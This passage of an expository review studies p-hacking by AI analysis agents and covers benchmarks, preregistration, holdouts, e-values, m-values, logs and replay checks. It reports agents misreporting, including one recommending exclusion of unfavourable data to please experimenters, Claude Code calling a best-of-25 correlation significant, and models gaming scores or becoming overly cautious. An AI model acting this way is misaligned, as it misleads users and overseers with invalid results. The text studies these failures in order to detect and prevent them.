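where *c* is 1 if the agent is on the same side of 0.05 as the answer key and 0 otherwise. An incomplete analysis scores zero.

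Suppose the answer key gives a p-value of 0.08 for the mathematics course. An agent that reports 0.08 scores 1. An agent that finds a way to report 0.04 scores 0.66, and one that reports 0.15, which is off by about the same factor in the other direction, scores 0.76. The scoring doesn't reward significance itself, and most of the penalty depends on how far the reported value is from the correct one, not on which side of the significance threshold it falls.

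To test the result, the researchers built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. In the table, a p-value is "close" if it is within 0.5 of the answer key on the Z scale. The figures are averages over three attempts.

| Model | Easy tasks, right conclusion | Easy tasks, conclusion right and p-value close | Hard tasks, right conclusion | Hard tasks, conclusion right and p-value close |
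|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |

Training brought a small model level with much larger ones, but performance on the hard tasks is still poor, since random guessing would get half the conclusions right. Much of the gain came from completing more tasks. When the 7-billion-parameter version attempted every task once, training reduced operational failures from 185 to 36 and errors in choosing a method from 50 to 29. The paper does not separate the wrong conclusions into false positives and missed effects, so it can't show whether any model favored significant results.

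The answer keys also call for caution. Miao, Mu and colleagues accept that several methods may be defensible for one task, but the stricter score counts only p-values near the reference. Many of the benchmark's references come from published papers. If an original author had chosen a specification because of the result it gave, an agent would score best by reproducing that choice. The training tasks avoid this problem because their data are simulated.

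### Why a valid p-value isn't enough

Rewarding an agent for matching an answer key should discourage p-hacking when the hypothesis is fixed. An agent that tried twenty specifications and chose the one with the smallest p-value would usually report a result far from the answer key.

Grading an agent's analysis against a reference result gives the agent no reason to avoid choosing among hypotheses. Suppose an agent tests 18 outcomes correctly and reports only the one with p = 0.01. A grader who checks that test against a reference for the same outcome will also get 0.01 and award full marks. In the simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, too, the chosen analyses were sound, and the only problem was how they were chosen. Miao, Mu and colleagues state that their evaluation covers single hypotheses and doesn't assess corrections for multiple comparisons.

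A single p-value from one dataset can't show whether the procedure behind it was valid, because validity depends partly on how the procedure selects what to report. A reward for sound selection would have to score the agent's claim on data it hasn't seen, which is easy in simulations. The grader could give 1 point if the chosen analysis is significant in the same direction in a fresh sample, −1 if it isn't, and 0 if the agent reports no finding. With no real effects, a reported finding would hold up 2.5% of the time and score −0.95 on average. The agent would gain from reporting a finding only if the finding had a better than even chance of holding up. The agent could still game this reward, for example by reporting only obvious facts, such as that people with high earlier scores also get high later ones.

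### An experiment to separate the three causes

The imitation, sycophancy and direct optimization explanations predict different reactions to the same data. An experimenter could simulate data on mathematics courses that have no effect, give the agent many outcomes and control variables, and vary three parts of the task independently. The experimenter would tell the agent in every prompt that the user wants a valid answer.

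| Change to the task | If the agent imitates the literature | If it is sycophantic | If it pursues a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user hopes for no effect instead of an effect | No change | Fewer significant results | No change |
| An automatic score favors p-values above 0.05 instead of below | No change | No change | Fewer significant results |
| The output is a journal article instead of an internal log entry | More significant results | No change | No change |

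The reversed wishes and scores are important for identifying why an agent reports significance. An agent that does so whenever a user hopes for an effect could be agreeing with the user or copying the literature, but only agreement with the user would also make it prefer null results when the user hopes for one. The prompts should describe the automatic score as a rough check that the user doesn't care about, so that chasing it at the expense of validity would count as gaming the score rather than obeying the user. With 200 datasets in each condition, a rise in false findings from 5% to 15% would usually be detectable. Datasets with real effects would show whether an agent avoided false findings simply by reporting no effects at all.

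Two further variations could test the rival account of sycophancy, in which the agent gives too much weight to claims. Either the user or an outside expert could express the hope for an effect, and either the user or a private grader could read the report. If this account is right, the agent should respond to the expert at least as much as to the user, whoever reads the report.

Changing prompts can show what an agent responds to, but not which part of its training is responsible. To test that, researchers could train copies of one small model in different ways. One copy would learn from artificial papers with mostly significant results, another from preferences that favor agreement, and a third from a reward for p-values below 0.05. Each would need a matched copy, trained respectively on balanced papers, neutral preferences or the Fisher-R1 reward. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin and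 Fox, 2026) splits the training reward into separate terms, including one for resisting social pressure and one for using the evidence provided, which could help refine the second comparison. All the copies would then analyze the same null data under a neutral prompt. The reinforcement learning for the larger Fisher-R1 model took about 36 hours on one machine, so the training is feasible, although a cause found in a small model might matter less in a large one.

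## Where legitimate exploration ends and p-hacking begins

Kucharski randomly generated a dataset on 100 people, with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behavior that had no real relationships among them. Kucharski then gave the data to Claude Code and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. A few minutes later, Claude reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities, with a correlation of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.019.

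Claude later estimated that it had run about 25 tests. By chance alone, an average of 1.25 of them would be significant at the 0.05 level, and about 0.5 would have a p-value of 0.019 or lower. If the tests were independent, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance in 38% of such datasets. Eleven variables form 55 pairs, so an agent that tested every pair should expect about one p-value that low by chance.

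Searching was reasonable, since Kucharski hadn't named a hypothesis. Claude also disclosed that it had looked across all correlations and group comparisons. Its mistake was to call the best result statistically significant as if it had run only one test. When Kucharski pointed out how many comparisons it had made, Claude multiplied the p-value by 25, got 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

A second session with the same data produced the claim that women took part in twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. Multiplying that by 25 to adjust for the number of tests still gives only 0.0025. Yet a p-value of 0.019 was described in the first session as the strongest result in the data. Either the sessions used different tests or one of the p-values was wrong. Adjusting for the number of tests helps only if the original p-values are correct.

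### Three reasons to remove the same people

Suppose an agent's first analysis of the mathematics course gives p = 0.08. The agent then adds one line of code that removes three people with scores of zero, and gets p = 0.04. The final script would be the same whatever the reason for the removal. The zeros might be coding errors for people who never sat the test, or real scores extreme enough to make a standard statistical test unreliable. Or the agent might have tried several exclusions and kept this one because it brought p below 0.05.

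What separates them is how the agent reached that script:

- **Dependence:** whether the agent would have made the same choice if the result had been different.
- **Disclosure:** whether readers can see what else the agent tried.
- **New data:** whether the agent tested the final claim on data that played no part in the search.

A p-value is invalid if the analysis was chosen because of its result. Disclosing the search doesn't make the p-value valid, but it lets readers treat the finding as a lead instead of the result of a test. Running the same analysis on new data gives a valid p-value, however untidy the search was. Exploration therefore becomes p-hacking when an agent searches for a significant result and then reports it as though it had planned that analysis from the start.

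The coding error is hard to classify. A zero that means "absent" is wrong whatever the p-value, so the agent should fix it. But if the agent looks for errors only after disappointing results, its procedure is still biased toward significant results. It can avoid this by checking the scores with the group labels hidden. It would still find odd zeros, outliers and skewed distributions, but it couldn't see which corrections would make the course look more effective.

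*Humans in the Loop* (Stevenson and Fischman, 2026) argues that economists make a related mistake when they treat the researcher as a calculator that carries out a method. A method's known properties can change dramatically once a person reacts to its output. For example, the instrumental variables technique estimates an effect from some outside source of variation, such as a lottery. The paper finds that, under plausible assumptions about researchers' behavior, these estimates can be badly biased even when a standard measure of that source's strength is 200, far above the traditional minimum of 10. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that reads each result before choosing its next step.

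### Preregistration

To preregister a study, the researcher writes down the outcome, sample, exclusions, controls, statistical test and decision rule, and files this plan before seeing the data. The plan can include conditions, such as "if more than 5% of tests are unfinished, exclude the unfinished ones". The researcher then runs the planned analysis and labels any other analysis exploratory.

Preregistering a good plan doesn't reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but a poor plan can. If the mathematics course truly adds 3 points, a test that adjusts for earlier scores would detect this 53% of the time. Leaving the adjustment out of the plan lowers that to 42%, and the researcher can't add it later without losing the protection of preregistration.

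The larger drawback is that a plan covers only what its author thought of. Suppose one of 25 possible relationships in a dataset is real, and strong enough that a single planned test of it would detect it 80% of the time. A researcher who registers a different relationship will miss it. The other safeguards let a researcher search first and still end with a valid test.

### Splitting the sample

The researcher randomly splits the data in half, lets the agent analyze one half without restriction, and withholds the other half. Once the agent has chosen one claim and one analysis, the researcher runs that analysis once on the withheld half. Nobody has to count how many analyses the agent tried, because none of them used that half.

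Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample at both stages. In the example with 25 relationships, the real one would appear strongest in the first half only about 41% of the time, assuming independent tests. If it did, the second half would confirm it about 51% of the time. The overall chance of finding it is therefore about 21%, compared with 80% for a researcher who knew in advance which relationship to test.

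Liu found a similarly large loss of statistical power in the experiment on forecasting stock returns. Testing the agents' forecasts on 360 later months gave false positives no more than 5% of the time. But when one predictor did explain 1% of the variation in returns, the test detected predictability in only 25–28% of the commercial agents' samples. An ordinary regression test on the 700 earlier months, corrected for the number of predictors, detected it in 56%, although its false-positive rate in these samples was 8%.

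The held-out data must also be independent of the rest. In another set of Liu's simulations, the same sequences of returns appeared in both periods, so some models passed by exploiting a repeated pattern. Splitting the data also doesn't remove flaws that both halves share. If keener students chose to take the course, both halves will overstate its benefit.

A data split works well alongside a record of the search. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes agents that searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts, with every attempt logged and a final evaluation on held-out data. That evaluation helps distinguish real improvements from quirks of the sample.

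### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction is the Bonferroni correction, which Claude eventually applied. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Because it uses all the data, it can work better than splitting the data when the list of tests is short and fixed. In the example with 25 relationships, it would find the real one 39% of the time. Raising that to 80% again would take about twice as many people.

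Correcting for multiple tests works only if every test is counted. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an automated research system whose software rejects a draft with two or more p-values unless the draft states how many tests the agent ran and corrects for all of them. Across 36 runs, two-thirds of all rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and the draft presented a non-significant one as a finding. But even a full count can't fix an adaptive search, in which the agent uses the data to decide which tests to run.

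Liu tried leaving the correction to the agent, adding one sentence to instruct it to report success only if it would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every specification it had evaluated.

| Model | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Real effects detected, no rule | Real effects detected, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
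| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but it made Sol and Terra far too cautious. A conventional test strict enough to give 1% false positives would have detected about 25% of the real effects. Opus did about as well as a conventional test with the same error rate. The sentence is easy to add and clearly useful, but it doesn't specify how the agent should make the correction, so users can't predict how much power they will lose.

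Readers who don't know how many tests were run can apply a stricter threshold. *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (2026) models researchers who adjust their p-hacking to whatever standard they face. Using figures from medical science, it recommends one-fifth of the usual significance level, or 0.01 instead of 0.05. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at 0.05 has a 59% chance at 0.01. If agents make searching for significant results much easier than it was for the researchers behind those figures, one-fifth may not be strict enough.

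### A holdout that lasts longer

An ordinary holdout, the part of the data kept back for testing, becomes less reliable with repeated use, as the test sets in Kaggle's prediction contests did. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout that limits what each check reveals.

In their method, called Thresholdout, the agent explores the training data freely but can access the holdout only through a program. The agent submits a quantity to check, such as the share of cases a model predicts correctly, and the program compares its average in the two datasets. If the averages are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. If they are far apart, the agent has probably overfitted, and the program returns the holdout average with random noise added. The number of checks the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the agent doesn't overfit too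 often.

A related method, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, which makes it easier to calculate how much stricter each test must be. Suppose an agent may make up to 100 checks but must stop after two failures. There are then at most 5,051 possible sequences of answers, compared with 2^100 if any number could fail. Testing each claim at 0.05/5,051, or about 0.00001, keeps the overall false-positive rate within 5%, even though each claim may depend on earlier answers. But 80% power at that threshold requires a holdout about 3.5 times as large as a single test at 0.05 would need.

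These methods suit large datasets and long searches, and would probably help little with the 200 adults from the mathematics course. They also work only if the agent has no other way to access the holdout, so the file can't be in a folder that the agent can open.

### POPPER and evidence that accumulates

Agents often run a series of tests and may stop once the evidence is strong enough. This is optional stopping, and with ordinary p-values it raises the false-positive rate. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that replaces p-values with e-values so that agents can stop this way without raising that rate.

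An e-value is a number, zero or higher, that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, even if the winnings go into another bet. The chance that one dollar ever grows to 1/α dollars is then at most α, so the analyst can stop at any time. POPPER converts each p-value with the formula

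*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

where κ is between 0 and 1. Its published example matches κ = 0.5, which gives 0.5/√*p*. The system multiplies the e-values together and declares support when the product reaches 10, for a false-positive limit of 10%.

The example tests whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signaling molecule:

1. A test of protein interactions gives p = 1.0, so the running product is 0.5.
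2. A test of whether the gene's activity tracks related genes across tissues gives p = 0.0088. Its e-value is 5.33, and the product rises to 2.67.
3. A test of genetic variants fails to produce a p-value.
4. A test of rare mutations gives p = 0.00047, and the product reaches 30.78, which is enough to stop. That total implies that the failed test counted as 0.5, as if its p-value had been 1.

One agent designs each test. It sees the p-values from earlier tests and the data's column names and descriptions, but not the data themselves. A relevance checker then rejects the test if its null hypothesis doesn't follow from the main null hypothesis. If a test could succeed for some unrelated reason, its success wouldn't be evidence about ZAP70. A second agent runs the tests that pass this check.

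The researchers shuffled columns of real data to create cases with no effect. DiscoveryBench, in the table below, contains published hypotheses from six fields. The two gene benchmarks concern the immune molecules interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point.

| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench | False positives: interleukin-2 | False positives: interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Power: interleukin-2 | Power: interferon-gamma |
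|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |

POPPER stayed at or near its 10% false-positive limit on all three benchmarks (10.3% is well within chance variation). Fisher's method detected more real effects but exceeded the limit every time. Because POPPER allows testing to stop at any point, each test counts for less. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the evidence threshold of 10 alone, which is 40 times stricter than 0.10.

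These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same formula gave false-positive rates of 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on interleukin-2. The mathematical guarantee assumes that every p-value is valid given everything that came before. Misinterpreting a p-value was the most common cause of the POPPER failures that Huang and colleagues examined, at 36%. Repeating a test can also break the guarantee. An agent that ran the same test on the same data ten times and multiplied the results would have a false-positive rate of about 16%, although POPPER's cap of three to five tests limits this.

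### Screening papers when tests are cheap

Editors usually can't enforce any of these procedures. They see a table of robustness checks and must guess how many others the author ran. The working paper by Fishman and Sekeres models this guess, and *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, by Sekeres, sets out a simpler model.

A hypothesis is either true or false. Each reasonable test of it comes out favorable with probability β if it is true and α if it is false. The author tries *n* tests and submits the favorable ones, and the editor publishes if there are at least *k*. A false hypothesis qualifies with probability

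P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≥ *k*)

which is the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* independent attempts. Suppose α is 5%, β is 50%, the editor wants three favorable tests, and one hypothesis in ten is true.

| Tests the author tried | False hypothesis qualifies | True hypothesis qualifies | Chance that a qualifying hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 98% |
| 20 | 8% | Over 99.9% | 60% |
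| 100 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 11% |

The three favorable tests look the same in every row. Once the author can afford 100 attempts, they tell the editor almost nothing.

According to dyb's summary of the working paper, Fishman and Sekeres estimated that agents can run such tests about 172 times faster than people. Their agent reproduced a paper's main result in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis in a comparison study took 40 hours. At that ratio, an editor who used to accept 50 checks would need about 7,000 to keep false discoveries at 5%. Fishman and Sekeres use this figure to argue that editors are counting the wrong thing, not that they should ask for 7,000 checks. A stricter p-value threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, because authors would respond by searching harder for results that meet it.

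They propose that authors commit to the whole search. Before anyone sees results, an agent lists every reasonable specification, and a second agent checks and edits the list. The software then runs only what is on the list and keeps a tamper-evident record of every result. An editor can inspect all the results or a random selection. In Sekeres's model, a random selection restores the results' value as evidence because the author couldn't choose which ones the editor sees. With the figures above, an editor who drew 20 tests at random and required six favorable ones would accept 98% of true hypotheses and 0.03% of false ones, however many tests the author had run.

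That calculation is too optimistic because it treats the tests as independent, although specifications that use the same people share the same chance imbalances. Sekeres acknowledges this weakness. The working paper does allow for correlation and finds only a small loss, with a set of specifications equivalent to about 85% as many independent ones. But that estimate is based on how similar neighboring results on a list are, which could miss an imbalance that affects every result in a paper.

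Using agents to assess the alternatives to a published paper's analysis looks affordable. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports costs of $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that AI reviewers will make such scrutiny common, since human reviewers have little time or incentive to look beyond a paper's text.

A complete list of specifications for one hypothesis still doesn't show how many hypotheses the author considered. If each false hypothesis has a 0.03% chance of passing the editor's audit, an author who can choose among 2,000 such hypotheses has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that passes. Sekeres considers this the main unsolved problem, because no amount of auditing within one hypothesis can fix it.

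### When the agent runs the analysis before writing the plan

Preregistration and committed lists depend on the plan being made before the analysis. With a public dataset, an agent could search all 720 specifications and then register the best one, just as a researcher can try prompts in private before registering one. The registration date would be accurate and the plan would match the paper exactly, so neither would reveal the earlier search.

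Technical seals can't show that a plan was written before anyone analyzed the data. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) labels its preregistered plan as written before computing and gives a fingerprint for it, a code calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited the file. The paper acknowledges that the fingerprint is "not externally timestamped". Such a code can show that the plan hasn't changed since the code was published. A timestamp would also show that the plan existed by a certain date, but someone could still have analyzed the data before then.

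An agent can also see the results early by accident if it prints each group's average score while reading the data file to write its plan.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes making researchers disclose what they tried beforehand in experiments whose participants are AI models, where another run costs pennies. Researchers would use the paper's template to report how many prompts they tested, which models they used, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro also ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an initial number sways a model's later estimates, as it does with people. Depending on the version, a researcher could report a strong effect, no effect or a reversed effect. Disclosure helps honest researchers and their readers, but it doesn't stop a dishonest researcher from omitting earlier attempts.

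Controlling access to the data is a stronger safeguard. A data holder can give the agent only a description of the columns, or a copy with the outcomes scrambled, and release the real outcomes after receiving the plan. Someone other than the researcher has to control access, because a researcher who already has the file can run any analysis in private. Using data that don't exist yet, such as test scores from the course's next intake, provides the same protection without a gatekeeper. When a language model labels the data, preregistering an analysis that will use the next model to be released provides similar protection.

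The objection therefore holds against treating preregistration as proof when the researcher already has the data. It is weaker against preregistration as a discipline, because a researcher who wants a valid answer can still use a plan to avoid being misled. Committing to report the whole list of specifications also reduces the benefit of looking at the data early. A researcher who has looked can no longer report only one lucky specification out of 720, but can still choose a hypothesis whose results look good across the full list.

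Even when the data files are locked, an AI analyst may have learned about the data during training. Liu gave the agents simulated returns with disguised predictors, partly to prevent recognition, and found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recall some real historical returns without any tools. With well-known public data, the results may therefore influence an agent's plan even if the agent has never opened the file. Using observations collected after the model's training ended avoids this problem.

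## Detecting selective analysis

Preregistration, held-out data and committed lists work only if the researcher adopts them before the analysis. A reader of a finished paper has to judge whether its author, or the author's agent, searched for the result, using only the report or sometimes also a log of the session. Agents have also made it easy to redo the analysis many times and see how unusual the reported result is.

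### Why a sound report proves little

Miao and colleagues had reviewers check the analyses from their persona experiment for major errors. The AI reviewer, Codex running GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), even though agents with opposing beliefs had reached opposing conclusions. It passed both sides at similar rates. People with PhD-level training in statistics also reviewed a sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis. They did not know that AI had produced the analyses. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

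These reviewers had little chance of noticing a search. They read a summary of each analysis about as detailed as a published paper, and under their instructions, choosing a different defensible measure or model was not a mistake. An AI agent had also already checked the error calculations and repaired them where necessary, so the agents' original work might have passed less often. The experiment shows that an agent can select its results without making the kind of error reviewers look for.

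Passing review was not strong evidence of soundness either. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. Two reviewers who each passed 78% of the analyses at random would agree on about 26.

The analytic choices described in a report partly predict the direction of its result. Miao and colleagues trained a model to predict from a specification's description whether its estimate was positive. When given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the model ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. This figure may be too high, because specifications from the same run can be near-copies and could appear in both the training and the test data. A reviewer could use such a model to notice that a paper's choices all lean the same way, but it could also help an author find choices that favor the desired answer.

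### What a session log adds

Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer, including the code the agent ran, the output, the models it abandoned and often its reasons for the next step. In the mathematics-course example, the final script might contain a single regression with p = 0.04, while the log could show that the agent first got p = 0.08, tried four other models and then removed three people from the data.

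*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product. In a number of sessions with experimenters who wanted positive results, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavorable days. The session records revealed these recommendations, whereas a final report could have presented the same exclusion as routine data cleaning.

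Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for papers written by AI scientist systems, because AI auditors caught post hoc selection more often with these records than from the paper alone. Even with the records, a flag is only a reason to look more closely. If one in ten papers involved post hoc selection, the auditors' detection rates imply that about one in five flagged papers would have the problem, compared with one in eight when the auditor sees only the paper.

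An auditor can also miss evidence that is in the log. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested auditors running GPT-5.6 Sol on records from several AI research systems. In one case, a report gave a coverage figure of 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The relevant summary omitted the true value but pointed to another file that contained it.

Sources differ on whether AI-assisted analysis leaves an auditable record by default. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) argues that it leaves none unless the analyst creates one. In one example, an analyst tries four specifications with an AI assistant and reports the most favorable, a 9% reduction with p = 0.01. The claim is too strong for coding agents that save logs, but it fits work spread over separate chats, where no single record contains all four attempts.

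A genuine log can also leave out the search. A researcher could try specifications by hand, on another computer or with another company's agent, then open a new session and ask for the one that gave the result they wanted. The submitted log would show a single regression that looks planned. Deleting earlier sessions has the same effect. Logs are therefore better at revealing a search than at ruling one out. They also can't show what the agent would have done with different data, which is the problem Gelman and Loken described.

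### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure that needs no record from the author. The m-value, short for multiverse value, compares a reported result with the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. Let *A* be a specification drawn from a distribution Π of defensible specifications, *T*(*A*) the result it gives, and *t*₀ the reported result. Then

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀), P(*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀)}

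The m-value is double the smaller of two shares, the share of specifications with results at least as low as the reported one and the share with results at least as high. The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. An m-value compares the reported result with what other analyses of the same data would have shown, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis might have shown on other data.

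Suppose agents produce 100 defensible specifications for the mathematics course, and a paper reports a Z statistic of 2.05 (p = 0.04). If only two of the 100 have a Z at least that high, the m-value is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. If 30 do, it is 0.60. The p-value is 0.04 in both cases, but in the first the paper reports a result that few other analyses would have given.

A hundred specifications give only a rough estimate of the m-value. Its standard error is 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*K*), where *q* is the smaller share and *K* is the number of independent specifications. In the first case the standard error is 0.028, so the true m-value could easily be 0.09.

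If authors picked their specifications at random from Π, their m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% would be below 0.05. A larger share of small values means the reported results are unusual for that set of analyses. A finding with a large m-value can still be false, as can one that passes robustness checks. A chance imbalance in the data can make most specifications agree, and an author who searched through hypotheses could report a typical analysis of the one that worked.

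### Agentic Bootstrap on the immigration data

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Agentic Bootstrap resamples analyses instead. Miao and colleagues applied it to the immigration question as follows:

1. A language model wrote personas for researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Agents carried out 20 runs per persona and logged roughly 6,000 specifications in total.
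3. Other agents critiqued and revised the specifications, and an AI reviewer rejected those with major errors, leaving 4,392.
4. The results of those 4,392 formed the reference distribution, and the middle 95% of them formed the Agentic Bootstrap interval.
5. The researchers calculated an m-value for each human result from its position in that distribution.

The reference distribution cost about $100, and anyone can reuse it for other claims about the same question and data. The interval for Z ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses could produce significant results in either direction. Measured in effect sizes, the interval was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

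Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams.

| Share of specifications | Agents' reference distribution | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All specifications, m below 0.05 | 5% | 13.5% |
| All specifications, m below 0.01 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Significant specifications only, m below 0.05 | 16.7% | 40% |

They interpret the excess among significant results as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

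### Other reasons for an unusual result

The table gives a reason for doubt. Every result outside the interval is significant, so the table's figures imply that about 34% of the human specifications were significant, compared with 30% of the agents'. A widespread search for significance should have produced a larger difference. A p-hacker can also stop at a Z of 1.96, but a result counted as extreme here only if its Z was above 2.9 or below −5.3.

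Standard errors may explain part of the excess. Agents had corrected the standard error calculations in the reference distribution, but the human results kept the standard errors the teams reported. A team that didn't cluster its standard errors would usually get a Z that is too large in magnitude. One human result had a Z of −12.2, which an understated standard error could easily produce.

The 897 human specifications were also clustered by team, with about 21 from each of 42 teams, but the test that Miao and colleagues used treats them as independent. The excess over 5% is about 76 specifications, so four unusual teams could account for all of it. The teams also had little reason to search for significance, since the organizers had promised them coauthorship whatever they found.

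An m-value also depends on the analytic choices that the comparison agents tend to make. When Gao and Xiao asked Codex in a follow-up whether trading volume had changed, Codex measured volume in shares in 34 of 35 runs and so found a fall. A paper that correctly reported a rise in dollar volume would have an m-value of about 0.06 or lower when compared with those runs, but it would agree with most of the 150 Claude runs.

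Miao and colleagues checked this dependence by rebuilding the immigration reference with Codex. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 and gave the same classification at 0.05 in 93% of cases. This agreement is more reassuring about the overall pattern than about any one paper. If both references flagged 13.5% of the human results, about a quarter of the results flagged by one would pass under the other. Agents from both companies may also overlook the same specifications. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never used, and Alizadeh and colleagues found no exact match between agents' specifications and human ones.

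A rare analysis may be the best one. Suppose the zeros in the mathematics-course data are coding errors, and only two of the 100 specifications remove them. Those two are right, but their m-value could be as low as 0.04. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why the author chose that analysis, but the author may have a good answer.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that m-values depend on the personas, prompts and models, and say that researchers must fix and report the whole procedure. Otherwise, an author could keep rebuilding the reference until the reported result looked typical, which would be another form of p-hacking.

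### Replaying the agent

If an agent did the analysis, a reader can also test how it makes its choices by rerunning it on random subsets of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues call this selective replay, and also use it to correct the reported p-value.

A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let *p* be the reported p-value, and suppose the agent is *r* times as likely to choose the analysis when its p-value is that low or lower. If there is no real effect, the chance of seeing such a p-value in an analysis that the agent has chosen is

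*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

In the simulated employment trials, Luna's choices imply an *r* of about 34, which raises a p-value of 0.05 to 0.64. In the immigration policy brief, *r* was 2.42, which raises the same p-value to 0.11. Because the same agent can select on one task but not another, *r* has to be estimated separately for each task. The reader also needs the exact model and prompt, and replaying a session is difficult if a user steered it in response to results.

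Rewolinski and colleagues instead check whether an agent would still answer yes if the data contained no relationship. They run the agent many times on the real data and many times on copies with each column shuffled separately. Both sets of runs include the same small changes to the task as their soccer runs. Each run again produces a score from 0 for no to 100 for yes, and the researchers then apply two checks to the scores.

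The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check measures how similar the scores are on real and shuffled data:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*_real(*x*), *f*_shuffled(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f* is the distribution of scores. The overlap is 0 if the two distributions share no scores and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes if the overlap is below 0.2. For example, suppose the agent always scores shuffled data near 30. If it scores the real data near 70 in 80% of runs and near 30 in the rest, the overlap is about 0.2.

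GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed 11 published datasets, with 100 runs on real data and 100 on shuffled data for each. Five datasets passed both checks, including the soccer data, and five failed both because the agent mostly answered no. For the remaining dataset, the question was whether schools with fewer students per teacher have better results. The agent leaned toward yes, with an average of 55.8, but the overlap was 0.28. A user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes on any of the 11 datasets.

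The shuffled data also provided direct evidence of selection. The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship where none existed, either because it misinterpreted statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace the checks. When a second agent estimated what share of reruns would give a higher score, its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual share (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

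A biased analysis can still pass both checks. For example, a useless mathematics course could appear to work if keener students had chosen to take it. Comparison with shuffled data is also a low standard. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with data in which a relationship explained only 1% of the variation in the outcome, the soccer dataset no longer passed, because the agent had answered yes to the weak relationship too.

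### Mapping the choices in 223 scripts

To decide whether a comparison set is reasonable, a reader needs to know what its analyses actually did. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, present a tool that works this out from the code instead of starting with a fixed list of decisions:

1. A language model finds the lines of each script that make an analytic decision and links them to any sentences in the report that describe it.
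2. It combines different descriptions of the same action into one option. Two actions count as the same if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did.
3. It groups competing options into a fork. The test is whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. If so, they belong to different forks.
4. A viewer displays the forks with the code behind them, and a person settles the doubtful cases.

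Balaji and colleagues tested the tool on the soccer data, using 204 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* and scripts from 19 human teams. It found 3,946 decisions, which it sorted into 777 options and 317 forks. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses. Seventeen were "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analyses split substantially between the options. A split counted as substantial if 1/Σ*s*² exceeded 1.5, where *s* is the share taking each option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2.

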